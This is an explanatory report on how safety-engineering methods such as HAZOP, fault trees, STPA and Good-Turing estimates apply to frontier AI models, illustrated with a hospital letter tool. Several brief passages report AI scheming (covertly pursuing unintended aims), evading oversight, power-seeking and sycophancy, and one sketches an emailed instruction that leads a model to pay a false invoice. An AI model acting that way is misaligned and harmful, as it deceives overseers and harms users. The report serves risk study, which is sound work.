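# Known-hazard analysis and speculative risk analysis for frontier AI models

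## What separates a known hazard from a speculative risk?

Risk analysis means working out how something could cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers do it for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and medical devices. Developers and regulators now try to do it for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. They draw on two approaches. In known-hazard analysis, assessors list the hazards of a system in a stated use, then rate and reduce each one. In speculative risk analysis, they reason in a structured way about harms that are plausible but have no record of occurrence. Speculative analysis can still be well founded, as when people plan for the failure of a dam that has never failed.

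### Hazards, risks and controls

Both approaches share a vocabulary, most of it older than AI. A pan of hot oil on a kitchen stove is a hazard, which is a condition or property of a system that can lead to harm. An event is a change in circumstances, such as a small child pulling on the handle, and the harm is the resulting burn. The risk combines the likelihood of that burn with its severity, so the same hazard carries a far larger risk in a house with a toddler. A control is a measure that changes the risk or holds it down, such as turning the handle to the wall or fitting a gate across the kitchen door.

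*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of how AI developers borrow from safety engineering, ranks eliminating a hazard above other controls. For example, baking potatoes instead of frying them eliminates the hazard of hot oil. When engineers can't eliminate a hazard, they reduce the likelihood of the harm, its severity or both. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

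People who write about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. The safety engineer Khlaaf (2023) tries to correct this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, where she uses "threat" as a security term for an undesirable event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. An assessor can list a hazard without knowing how often it will lead to harm, but rating a risk requires judging both likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the harder of the two to judge when a harm has no history.

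International standards also use a wider term, risk source, for anything that can give rise to risk alone or in combination, including hazards. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that other risk sources are not harmful in themselves, such as ambiguous decision authority. In the kitchen, that would be two parents who each assume the other is watching the child.

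Risk management uses these terms in a fixed order, which Ziosi and colleagues take from the main standards. Suppose a nursery school wants to start cooking lunch on site.

1. Scope. The staff settle what they are assessing: which kitchen, which equipment, who works there and whether children can get in. They also decide in advance how much risk they will accept.
2. Identification. They list the hazards, the events that could follow, the controls already in place and the consequences. The usual product is a hazard register, a maintained list of hazards with their causes, ratings, controls and owners.
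3. Analysis. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. Evaluation. They compare those estimates with the limits they set at the start.
5. Mitigation. They reduce whatever exceeds the limits until it no longer does.

Mature industries can set very exact limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In practice, the steps of an assessment overlap and assessors repeat them, but every later step is limited to the scope already set. For example, a risk register that covers a kitchen only when its door is locked will omit hazards from an open day, when visiting families walk through.

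### Three kinds of ignorance

How well anyone can do the analysis step depends on what kind of thing they don't know. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to estimate catastrophic harm from frontier AI, uses drug side effects as the easy case. Many drugs strain the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and roughly how much it harms the patient, so the open question about a new drug is how often a given dose causes it. A trial with enough patients can measure that frequency.

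In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described what is now called Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list what might happen but cannot assign probabilities to it. They may still be able to estimate how severe an event would be. Carpenter and colleagues open with an example from terrorism insurance in the United States, where a federal programme asks insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb scattered 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Insurers can produce a figure because the scenario specifies the street corner, the size of the charge and the direction of the wind. But no such attack has happened anywhere, so they have no record from which to estimate how often one would occur.

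Then there are events that nobody has listed. John Kay and Mervyn King named this condition "radical uncertainty" in 2020, and it defeats the arithmetic at an earlier point. In the standard theory of probability, the chance that one of several non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their separate chances:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

To use the rule, an analyst must be able to say what A and B are. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that not every theorist accepts the full formal version of this requirement, but the practical obstacle remains. An analyst can always add "something else" to the register, but without a description of the hazard, they have no basis for estimating a loss or choosing a control.

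### How a risk changes category

Carpenter and colleagues use these distinctions to divide events into three categories: events that people have observed, events that people have imagined but not yet observed (like the Atlanta bomb), and events that nobody has imagined. They also build a mathematical model on this division. Events move only from unimagined toward observed, either because somebody thinks of them and writes them down or because they happen. Writing scenarios speeds up this movement and guards against what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

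Between imagining a harm and observing it, there is often a middle stage in which people can demonstrate part of it in a test. A chemist may suspect that a drug is toxic, an animal study may confirm it, and patients may fall ill if the drug reaches the market anyway. With AI, the middle stage can last a long time. The fear that AI might help a terrorist make a chemical weapon began as a scenario. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a molecule-generating model, MegaSyn, had produced a range of toxic compounds, including the nerve agent VX. The result established a hazard by showing that a model can propose such molecules, but it did not establish the harm, which also requires a person with the intent, a laboratory and the ingredients. Tests can also cast doubt on a feared harm. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams playing malicious groups planned biological attacks, and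 access to the language models of the time made little appreciable difference to their plans. Because a single scenario can contain one step that an experiment has confirmed, another that an experiment has put in doubt and several that rest on reasoning alone, labeling the whole scenario "known" or "speculative" hides most of what an assessor needs to know.

A second scheme, the known/unknown matrix, is named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who made its phrases famous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the standard tests that score AI models for safety. The paper classifies each risk by whether the testers are aware of it and whether anyone understands it, in the sense of having evidence about how it arises.

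| | Aware? | Understand? | Example in AI | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Yes | Yes | Toxic text in response to established prompts | Measure it with a repeatable test |
| Known unknown | Yes | No | New tricks for getting past a model's safeguards | Model scenarios and search for variants |
| Unknown known | No | Yes | Worse performance on data unlike the training data, where safety testers overlook it | Review what other fields already know |
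| Unknown unknown | No | No | Harmful behaviour that appears only when many models interact | Explore without a fixed list |

Known unknowns correspond roughly to Knight's uncertainty, and unknown unknowns to radical uncertainty. The unknown known, a risk that one group has documented and another fails to check, adds something to the three-way division. It also exposes a weakness in that division, because Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that nobody forgets an event once somebody has imagined or observed it. In real organisations, people forget or never read other departments' reports. Whether a hazard counts as known therefore depends partly on who assesses it.

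Whether a hazard counts as known also depends on how finely the assessor describes it. "Users will try to get past the safeguards" is about as well known as anything in the field, but the wording that will succeed next month is unknown. Yu and colleagues treat a search for new attacks within a familiar category as work on a known unknown. That is sensible, though it means an assessor can move a risk from one cell to another just by renaming it.

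A risk's category can change over time. The matrix lists sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, as an unknown unknown because researchers found it without having predicted it. Feakins and colleagues treat the same behaviour as an acknowledged side effect of a common training method, one that a developer may knowingly accept as residual risk. Discovering and documenting the behaviour was enough to change its category. Learning how often a harm occurs takes longer. Modern medicine needed over a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that let doctors count and compare the harms of drugs.

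### Models, systems and what a model can do

Where assessors look for hazards in AI also depends on whether they are assessing a model or a system. A model is the trained network itself, and a system is what somebody builds around it, including the interface, standing instructions, filters, and connections to email, files or the web. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a European Union document that developers may follow to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, written by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, covers models, not systems. But signatories agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software that others may build the model into and the computing power available when it runs, since both affect what the model does in the world.

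Three properties need separate attention. A model's capabilities are what it can do, its propensities are what it tends to do, and its affordances are what a particular deployment lets it do through its tools, permissions and access. For an assistant that handles a company's email, the ability to write a convincing fraudulent invoice is a capability, and how readily it writes one, on request or unprompted, is a propensity. Whether it can send the invoice or only leave a draft for a person to approve is an affordance, which the company can change in a settings menu without changing the model.

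The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk. The capabilities it lists include cyberattack skills, persuasion and the ability to evade human oversight. The propensities include discriminatory bias, "power-seeking" and the tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact, which analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, use as their example. The Code uses "affordances" more broadly than everyday speech does, to include the level of human oversight and the number of users.

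A model's capabilities, propensities and affordances can vary independently. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. They report that a training method reduced the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is a change in propensity, and the figures are not evidence that the model lost the ability to scheme. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and treat affordances and the setting of deployment less systematically. This is a gap because a dangerous ability matters far more in a model with access to a bank account than in one without.

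Hazard identification needs a scope, and a frontier model has no fixed scope when its training ends. Feakins and colleagues say that safety management always begins with scoping, but concede that it is currently unclear which hazardous events the developer of such a model should identify. Khlaaf argues that without a defined envelope of operation, evaluating general models becomes "intractable", because they have too many applications and each brings its own risks. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no comparable procedure exists for a generic vehicle meant to go anywhere. Khlaaf would have assessors first write down the envelope as an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. But the same model may tutor a chemistry student and, with different tools attached, edit a company's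 payroll software, while other firms retrain it for purposes its developer never hears about. A developer needs a scope to finish a list of hazards, but a narrow one will leave out uses that people later find.

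## How does a defined use let engineers list hazards in advance?

Suppose a hospital wants to use a frontier model to draft discharge letters. When a patient goes home, a ward doctor writes to the patient's family doctor with the diagnosis, treatment, current medicines and any allergies. The model would draft this letter from the patient's record, and the ward doctor would correct and approve it. The same model could write a sonnet or malware, but the hospital's safety engineers can leave those uses aside and study the letters.

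A defined use specifies a tool's purpose, users and operating conditions, which helps engineers list hazards in four ways. If a hospital tool drafts letters to family doctors, the engineers know what the letters are meant to do, so they can look for ways a letter could fail to do it. They know who will use the tool and can find out how tired those people are at the end of a shift. The inputs are limited because every draft starts from a record in the hospital's own format. The engineers can also identify the people a bad letter would hurt, such as a patient whose family doctor doesn't know they are allergic to penicillin.

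The definition has to cover more than the intended use. Ziosi and colleagues argue that assessors must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and they say most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. One easily foreseen scenario is a junior doctor on a ward who already has the record open in the tool and asks it what dose to prescribe.

### Writing down the operating conditions

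The hospital can record these limits in an operational design domain (ODD), as Khlaaf recommends. She takes the idea from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on a city street in snow. Her taxonomy has five categories, each with subcategories: the application, the users and other people involved, the "vector" (the part or interface through which a hazard can enter or spread), protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. She encourages assessors to add their own categories, and the hospital needs to add one for its working limits.

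| Category | Entry for the letter tool |
|---|---|
| Application | Human health: first drafts of discharge letters for adults leaving six general medical wards |
| Users and others involved | Ward doctors edit and approve drafts. Family doctors and patients read the letters. |
| Vector | Typed patient records go in, and a draft appears on the ward doctor's screen. The tool can't search the web or send a letter. |
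| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race and language, including patients who gave their history through an interpreter |
| Assets | Confidential records, the log of drafts and edits, doctors' time |
| Working limits (added) | Records in English, one approved version of the model, approval on the day of discharge. No children, no maternity patients, no handwritten notes. |

Khlaaf pays particular attention to the people who supervise an AI system, because a developer can cite a human reviewer as a safeguard without explaining what the reviewer does. Her taxonomy includes nine possible roles for that person. "A doctor approves every letter" could mean that the doctor has five minutes to compare the draft with the record, or that the doctor signs so the hospital knows whom to hold accountable. The number of errors the doctor catches will be very different in these two cases.

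Khlaaf would have assessors go through every category and subcategory, including those that don't look risky, and consider how they interact. For example, considering language and input data together brings up the case where a patient's interpreter mentions an allergy and a nurse types it into a free-text note, leaving the record's allergy field empty.

### Departures from the intended function

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to find dangers in the design of a process plant. A team divides the design into parts and writes down what each part should do. It then combines each intention with a fixed set of guidewords, usually *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. For a cooling pipe, this produces deviations such as "no flow" and "reverse flow". For each deviation that could plausibly happen, the team records the causes,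 the consequences, the existing safeguards and any changes needed.

One intention for the hospital tool is that the letter states every allergy in the patient's record. Three guidewords produce three different hazards.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The letter mentions no allergy | The allergy appears only in a free-text note | The family doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who reacts to it |
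| As well as | The letter adds an allergy the patient doesn't have | The model misreads "mother allergic to penicillin" | Doctors avoid the best antibiotic for years |
| Other than | The letter names the wrong substance | The model writes "penicillamine", a different drug, for "penicillin" | The warning fails, and no blank space prompts anyone to query it |

Most people would realize without help that an allergy could be left out. The guidewords are useful because they also make a team consider that an allergy could be invented or wrong.

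HAZOP can only find departures from intentions that somebody has written down. If nobody wrote that the letter should go only to people entitled to read it, no guideword will lead analysts to the hazard of someone else receiving it. HAZOP can also miss harm that comes from the intention itself. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) makes the similar point that dividing a system into functions doesn't help analysts find missing functions or functions that are unsafe as designed. Suppose a letter accurately reports a termination of pregnancy, and the hospital posts a copy to the address the patient shares with her parents. The tool has worked exactly as the hospital intended, but her parents may read the letter. Khlaaf accuses AI developers of overlooking this kind of harm when they assume a system is safe because it does what its makers intended.

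### Failing parts and chains of events

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. For each part, analysts list the ways it could fail and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They usually also rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The letter tool has four main parts: the link that fetches the record, the model, the editing screen and the service that delivers the approved letter. The link might time out after fetching half a record, and the model would then write a fluent letter that lists only three of the patient's seven medicines, with no visible sign that any are missing. If engineers identify this failure before the tool reaches a ward, they can design it to block drafts based on incomplete records.

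A fault tree starts from the harm and works down to its causes. The top event in the hospital's tree is a patient suffering harm because a letter omitted an allergy. An AND gate below it joins three events, all of which must happen: the draft omits the allergy, the ward doctor approves it without noticing, and somebody later gives the patient a drug they are allergic to, causing a reaction. Below the omission, an OR gate joins two possible causes. The model may drop an allergy listed in the record's allergy field, or overlook one mentioned only in free text.

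Suppose each of the two causes leads to an omission in one letter in 4,000, so about one letter in 2,000 has an omission. Ward doctors catch 90% of the omissions, and 10% of those they miss lead to harm. When causes are rare, analysts can closely approximate the probability at an OR gate by adding the probabilities of the causes. At an AND gate they multiply the probabilities, provided each one assumes that the earlier events have already happened.

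P(harm per letter) = (1/4,000 + 1/4,000) × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/200,000

The hospital sends 50,000 letters a year, so it can expect 25 omissions. Ward doctors would miss 2.5 of these, and 0.25 would harm a patient, an average of one harm every four years. If the harms occur independently, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%.

The result depends heavily on the 90% catch rate. The hospital might have measured that rate on letters with all sorts of errors, many easier to notice than a missing allergy. If doctors catch only half of the missing allergies, the expected count rises to 1.25 harms a year.

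Multiplying probabilities also gives the wrong answer when one event causes another. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft with lithium-ion batteries. Its manufacturer had determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight-hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the aircraft's system for clearing smoke. An analyst who treated the battery and the smoke system as independent would have multiplied two small probabilities and underestimated the risk of both failing together.

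### When nothing has broken

Khlaaf argues that FMEA and fault trees suit hardware much better than software. A valve wears out or radiation damages a circuit, and engineers can measure how often this happens across thousands of identical parts. Software fails because of flaws in its design. Her example is a race condition, in which two processes wrongly use the same data at the same time. Engineers have to correct the design, and knowing how often a component fails does little to help them find the flaw. Software engineers therefore usually follow stricter development methods as the stakes rise. Khlaaf thinks even this works poorly for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

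The hospital can measure its rate of one omission in 2,000 letters like an ordinary failure rate, but the result is usable only while the mixture of patients stays the same. If most omissions involve patients who spoke through an interpreter, the rate for those patients is far higher than one in 2,000, and the hospital's overall rate will rise when it opens a ward that serves more of them, even though no part of the tool has worn out or changed.

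Leveson and Thomas object more broadly that traditional methods assume analysts can study the parts separately and then combine the results, which worked reasonably well for electromechanical systems. The Mars Polar Lander was lost when its software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Sensors on the landing legs had given false signals as the legs unfolded, and the software treated the signals as a landing. Engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the device disabled them, and tow trucks had to clear them from the deck.

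The letter tool could lose an allergy in the same way. Suppose the hospital specifies one-page letters, and the model meets the limit by leaving out an old allergy. To save the doctor time, the screen highlights the sentences about new treatment, and the doctor checks only those. Every part has met its specification, so engineers who use FMEA to look for broken parts may find nothing to record.

Fault trees also handle feedback poorly. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, criticise methods that trace a failure back through a chain of events to a single root cause, because effects in complex systems often feed back into their causes. If the tool's drafts are good for six months, the doctors will probably check them less closely, which will lower the catch rate in the hospital's fault tree. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list causes that belong to no component, such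 as pressure to work faster and staff who stop responding to frequent alarms.

### Analysing who controls what

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the four-step method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. It assumes that accidents can happen when parts interact badly, even if none of them has failed.

1. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The hospital's losses would include injury to a patient and disclosure of private information. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "the hospital releases a letter without information that the next prescriber needs". The handbook recommends starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a single component or use the word "unsafe". Turning each hazard around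 gives a constraint: the hospital must not release such a letter.

2. They draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back. The ward doctor controls the release of the letter, and her feedback is the draft and the patient's record. Above her, the hospital's IT team decides which wards can use the tool, with error reports as its feedback.

3. They examine each control action for four ways it could cause a hazard: someone doesn't take it, someone takes it in the wrong circumstances, the timing or order is wrong, or it stops too soon or lasts too long. The doctor might never approve the letter, so the family doctor sees the patient without it. She might approve a draft that lacks an allergy, or approve a good draft an hour before the pharmacist changes the prescription. Duration applies only to continuous actions, so it doesn't fit a single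 click of approval. It does fit the IT team's restriction of the tool to six wards, which the team could lift before it has enough error reports to judge by.

4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen. Perhaps the doctor approves the draft because a green tick appears beside it. She believes the tick means that the tool has compared the draft with the record, when it only means that the draft is finished.

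Engineers would struggle to find this last scenario by listing broken parts, because the tick appears exactly when the programmer intended. The scenario also shows that the screen must display the record's allergies beside the draft and distinguish "none found" from "not checked".

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes that the other methods found and many more, at lower cost. This claim warrants some caution because Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook cites presentations at workshops on the method as evidence. The claim that STPA finds additional causes is easier to accept, because the method includes software, human decisions and missing requirements from the start.

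STPA also has gaps. A control structure doesn't usually capture physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. The analysis produces scenarios and requirements but doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur, so the hospital still needs the arithmetic from its fault tree. If the analysts leave someone out of the diagram, such as the relative who reads the letter aloud to a blind patient, they are unlikely to find the hazards that involve that person.

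### An entry in the hazard register

The hospital collects the results in its hazard register. Khlaaf provides a template with a field for each category of the ODD. Her sample entry concerns an image classifier that misses skin cancer in patients with darker skin because its training data underrepresented them. She rates this hazard 2B, meaning the second-highest of four severity levels (2) and of five frequency levels (B). The hospital's entry for the omitted allergy follows the template and adds rows for the existing control and the person responsible.

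| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | H7 |
| Source | System design: the model selects what goes into the letter |
| Hazard | The draft omits an allergy that appears in the patient's record |
| Trigger | The allergy appears only in free text, or the model drops it from the allergy field |
| Application | Discharge letters, adult medical wards |
| Users and others involved | Ward doctor, family doctor, patient |
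| Vector | Input data, model, editing screen |
| Protected characteristics | Language |
| Assets | Patient data |
| Potential effects | Allergic reaction, possibly fatal |
| Existing control | The ward doctor checks each draft against the record |
| Rating | 1D (catastrophic, remote): 0.25 expected harms a year |
| Further controls | Ordinary software copies the allergy field into every letter. The screen displays free-text mentions of reactions. |
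| Rating afterwards | 1D until a trial shows a lower rate |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist, who reviews the entry after any change of model |

The severity is 1 because Khlaaf's top level includes death, although most allergic reactions are far milder. Calling one expected harm every four years "remote" is a judgement, so the hospital needs to define the term and apply it consistently. Codes like 1D and 2B help staff decide which hazard to deal with first, but staff can't add them up to find the tool's total risk.

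The hospital can also use the entry to compare controls, but the average share of omissions that doctors catch can mislead. Suppose doctors already check each draft against the allergy field. They might catch 99% of the allergies the model drops from that field and only 81% of those it drops from free text, which averages 90% if each source accounts for half of the 25 omissions. Of the 2.5 bad letters that leave the hospital each year, about 2.4 would then involve free text. Copying the field with ordinary software would prevent half of the omissions but reduce the expected harm only from 0.25 to about 0.24 a year. The hospital would reduce harm much more by having nurses complete the allergy field at admission, or by finding mentions of reactions in the notes and showing them to the doctor.

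### Judging whether the list is complete

Analysts can check that they applied every guideword to every intention, considered every category of the ODD and traced every loss to at least one hazard. These checks reveal skipped steps but not items that the analysts never listed, so teams also read incident reports from similar systems, bring in people who do the job and run trials. The hospital might ask a ward clerk, who knows that letters for patients with the same surname sometimes end up in the wrong envelope.

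ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, explicitly addresses what the list leaves out in automated driving. It covers harm caused by shortcomings in a vehicle's specification or performance, rather than by broken equipment. For example, a working camera may still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. It excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, and leaves faulty equipment to ISO 26262.

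ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about a scenario and whether the vehicle handles it safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers have evidence that the vehicle copes | Developers must change the vehicle or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
| Unknown | The vehicle would cope, but nobody has checked | The vehicle could cause harm in a way nobody has identified |

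Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a guide from a company that sells simulation software, describes the priority as finding unknown unsafe scenarios and making them known. Adding a scenario to the list doesn't make the car safer by itself, but it allows developers to address it.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on applying the standard to AI, sets out the order of work. Developers first identify hazards and set limits on acceptable risk. They then look for weaknesses in the vehicle and for triggering conditions, the features of a scene that expose those weaknesses. Adee, in a thesis on automated driving, notes that the standard refers developers to FMEA and fault trees for this analysis. Next, developers test the known unsafe scenarios and search for unknown ones, modifying the vehicle whenever the risk exceeds the limits. After release, they keep watching for new problems and feed them back into the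 process.

Developers can never show that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report on vehicle testing, they need to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and that it is unlikely enough to meet an unknown unsafe one. They therefore need a way to estimate how often the vehicle will meet a scenario they have never seen.

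### Estimating what testers haven't seen

The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Testers count the types that have turned up exactly once and divide by the number of observations:

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ observations

Suppose reviewers check 400 letters from the hospital's trial and sort them by the kind of error each contains, if any. Six kinds of error appear in exactly one letter each, so an estimated 6 ÷ 400 = 1.5% of future letters would contain a kind of error that didn't appear in the trial. At 50,000 letters a year, that is about 750 letters.

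This works because any of the 400 letters could have been the one the reviewers read last. Only six letters contain a kind of error found in no other letter, so only those six would have revealed a new kind if read last. The chance that letter 401 reveals a new kind should therefore be about 6 in 400.

The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee from earlier statistical work that, with 95% confidence, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N), where N is the number of observations. For 400 letters this is about 26 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true figure as high as 27%. The actual error will often be much smaller, because the formula has to hold for every possible pattern of errors. To get the guarantee down to one percentage point, a hospital would need about 257,000 letters, or five years' output.

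Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to software testing by treating program behaviours as species and test inputs as the animals an ecologist catches. In one example, an automated tester fed 973 million inputs to an image-processing program over a week. It found 5,392 distinct paths through the code and no crashes. Böhme estimated from the number of paths seen only once or twice that the tester could eventually reach 5,408, which meant it had found 99.7%. When testing has exposed no vulnerability, the Good-Turing estimate also gives an approximate upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one.

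These figures apply only to errors the tester can detect. Böhme compares this limit to a net that can't trap species smaller than its mesh. The hospital's reviewers compare letters with records, so they won't count an error that was already in the record.

The count also depends on how the reviewers define a type. If they merge their six rare errors into two broad types, "wrong medicine" and "wrong date", each type appears in several letters and the estimate falls to zero, even though the letters have not changed. The estimate does not measure severity either. A 1.5% chance of a new type of error would stop the project if the error could poison somebody, but would hardly matter if it were a spelling mistake.

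Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt the idea to a developer who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good enough. Guarantees for a fixed sample no longer hold in that case, because the developer is more likely to stop on a lucky run. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and this limit remains valid no matter when the developer stops. They tested it on 5,001 sessions with AI coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering method identified 538 categories of failure. Testing took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the limit below 10%, which is a lenient target. Using a cheaper, imperfect labeller for most of the checking cut the number of verified labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

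The calculation assumes a stable source of cases. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between testing and use if they know its size. For example, if kidney patients make up 40% of the test letters and 10% of the real ones, a new failure in a kidney patient's letter counts a quarter as much. If the source can change arbitrarily, past cases can't be used to predict the next one, and no correction is possible. They couldn't test the stability assumption in their trial because they drew every session from the same fixed pool.

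Böhme's experiments show how far off a forecast can be when the source changes. Ten minutes into one run, he forecast that the tester would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements after fifteen minutes. It covered 83.3%, because it had used what it had already found to choose better inputs. If the hospital's supplier replaces the underlying model, the change will be larger. The 400 letters will then have come from a tool the hospital no longer uses, and the reviewers will have to start counting again.

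## Why is such a list incomplete for a frontier model?

The hospital could fill in its register because it knew what the letter tool was for. Before release, the safety engineers at the company that trained the tool's underlying model have only a model that takes in and produces text, which hospitals, banks, schools and members of the public will soon use. They lack most of the information they would need to repeat the hospital's analysis.

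| Input to the analysis | Letter tool | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell the family doctor what happened in hospital | None in particular |
| Users | Ward doctors | Anyone with an account or a copy |
| Material it works on | Patient records in one format | Any text, and often images and code |
| Connections | The record system and an editing screen | Whatever a customer attaches |
| People at risk | Patients and their families | Depends on the use |
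| Sample of cases | 400 letters from a trial | Test questions that the developer chose |

The engineers can still do some of the analysis. They can name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, as in the first step of STPA. But they can't draw the control structure without knowing who will approve the model's output and what that person will see. They can put "a patient comes to harm" at the top of a fault tree, but to calculate its probability they would need to know how often a ward doctor catches the model's errors, and they have no ward in which to measure that.

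### No intention to deviate from

An analyst needs a stated intention to apply HAZOP's guidewords to. Ziosi and colleagues describe one source of these, the detailed specifications of model behaviour that developers write to guide the people who train and evaluate their systems. If the intention is that the model declines to help anyone build a weapon, *No* describes a model that helps. *More* describes a model that also refuses to tell a student how fertiliser works. *Part of* might describe a model that declines in English but answers in another language.

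Specifications like this cover the model's general conduct but contain little about particular tasks. The hospital required a letter to state every allergy, but the developer has not written down what belongs in a discharge letter, a lease or an irrigation schedule. "Be accurate and helpful" applies to all of them but is too vague for an analyst to work out what *part of* or *other than* would mean in each case.

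### Uses that multiply

Khlaaf's taxonomy lists 17 areas of application, from conservation to marketing. Suppose a model can connect to ten tools, and a customer can switch each one off, make it read-only, or allow it to act. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 configurations, or just over a million combinations across the 17 areas, without counting differences among users.

Most of these combinations add little to the list, so engineers can group them. For example, a model that can read a calendar hardly needs a new entry when it can also read the weather forecast. Grouping becomes risky when tools interact. A deceptive email may do little harm if the model can only read email, but if it can also make payments, a stranger may be able to email it an instruction to pay a false invoice. Ten tools form only 45 pairs, so a team could check every pair for such problems. But customers also build their own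 tools, which the developer may never see.

It is also unclear who should check for hazards. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier AI makes producers and users harder to tell apart, since firms retrain models and build them into further products. They know of no standard way to list these dependencies or to assign responsibility where two products connect. The developer may therefore expect the company that connected the payment system to handle the false invoice, while that company assumes the developer has dealt with deceptive emails.

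### Abilities that nobody specified

Engineers can find out what a conventional program can do by reading its requirements and code. Khlaaf points out that several established techniques depend on this, such as static analysis, which examines code without running it, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. These techniques don't carry over to a model that learns its behaviour from data, so she wants the scrutiny to extend to where the data came from.

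Training data is only a partial guide to a model's abilities. A developer who trains a model on chemistry papers can expect it to know some chemistry but can't predict which problems it will be able to solve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) observes that people prompt models to do many tasks that developers didn't explicitly include in training, and that the full range of such tasks is probably unknown. If a register has no entry for a harmful ability, the model may lack that ability, or nobody may have asked the model to try.

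### Abilities that arrive after release

Even if the developer somehow lists every ability on the day of release, the list can go out of date without any change to the model. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues report that this outperformed ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Anyone with access to a model that large could improve its reasoning by rewording a request.

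Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can also add abilities. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. Shortly afterwards, other researchers produced the same ability to follow instructions in smaller models with a different architecture. A developer who had ruled out this ability because its model was small would soon have had to reconsider.

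Users may also try harder than the testers did. Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluations may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts and weaker tools than people will later give it. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. If the user can tell when one has worked, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, they can keep trying until one does.

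P(at least one success in 10 attempts) = 1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

P(at least one success in 200 attempts) = 1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

A tester who stops after ten attempts will probably record a failure, even though a determined user would almost certainly succeed in an afternoon.

These changes also undermine the Good-Turing estimate the hospital used, which relies on new cases coming from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 conversations in January and finds 50 kinds of fault that appear exactly once, so it estimates that 0.5% of future conversations will contain a new kind. In February it connects the model to a web browser. A fifth of conversations now use the browser, and 5% of those, or 1% of all conversations, contain a fault that couldn't have occurred without it.

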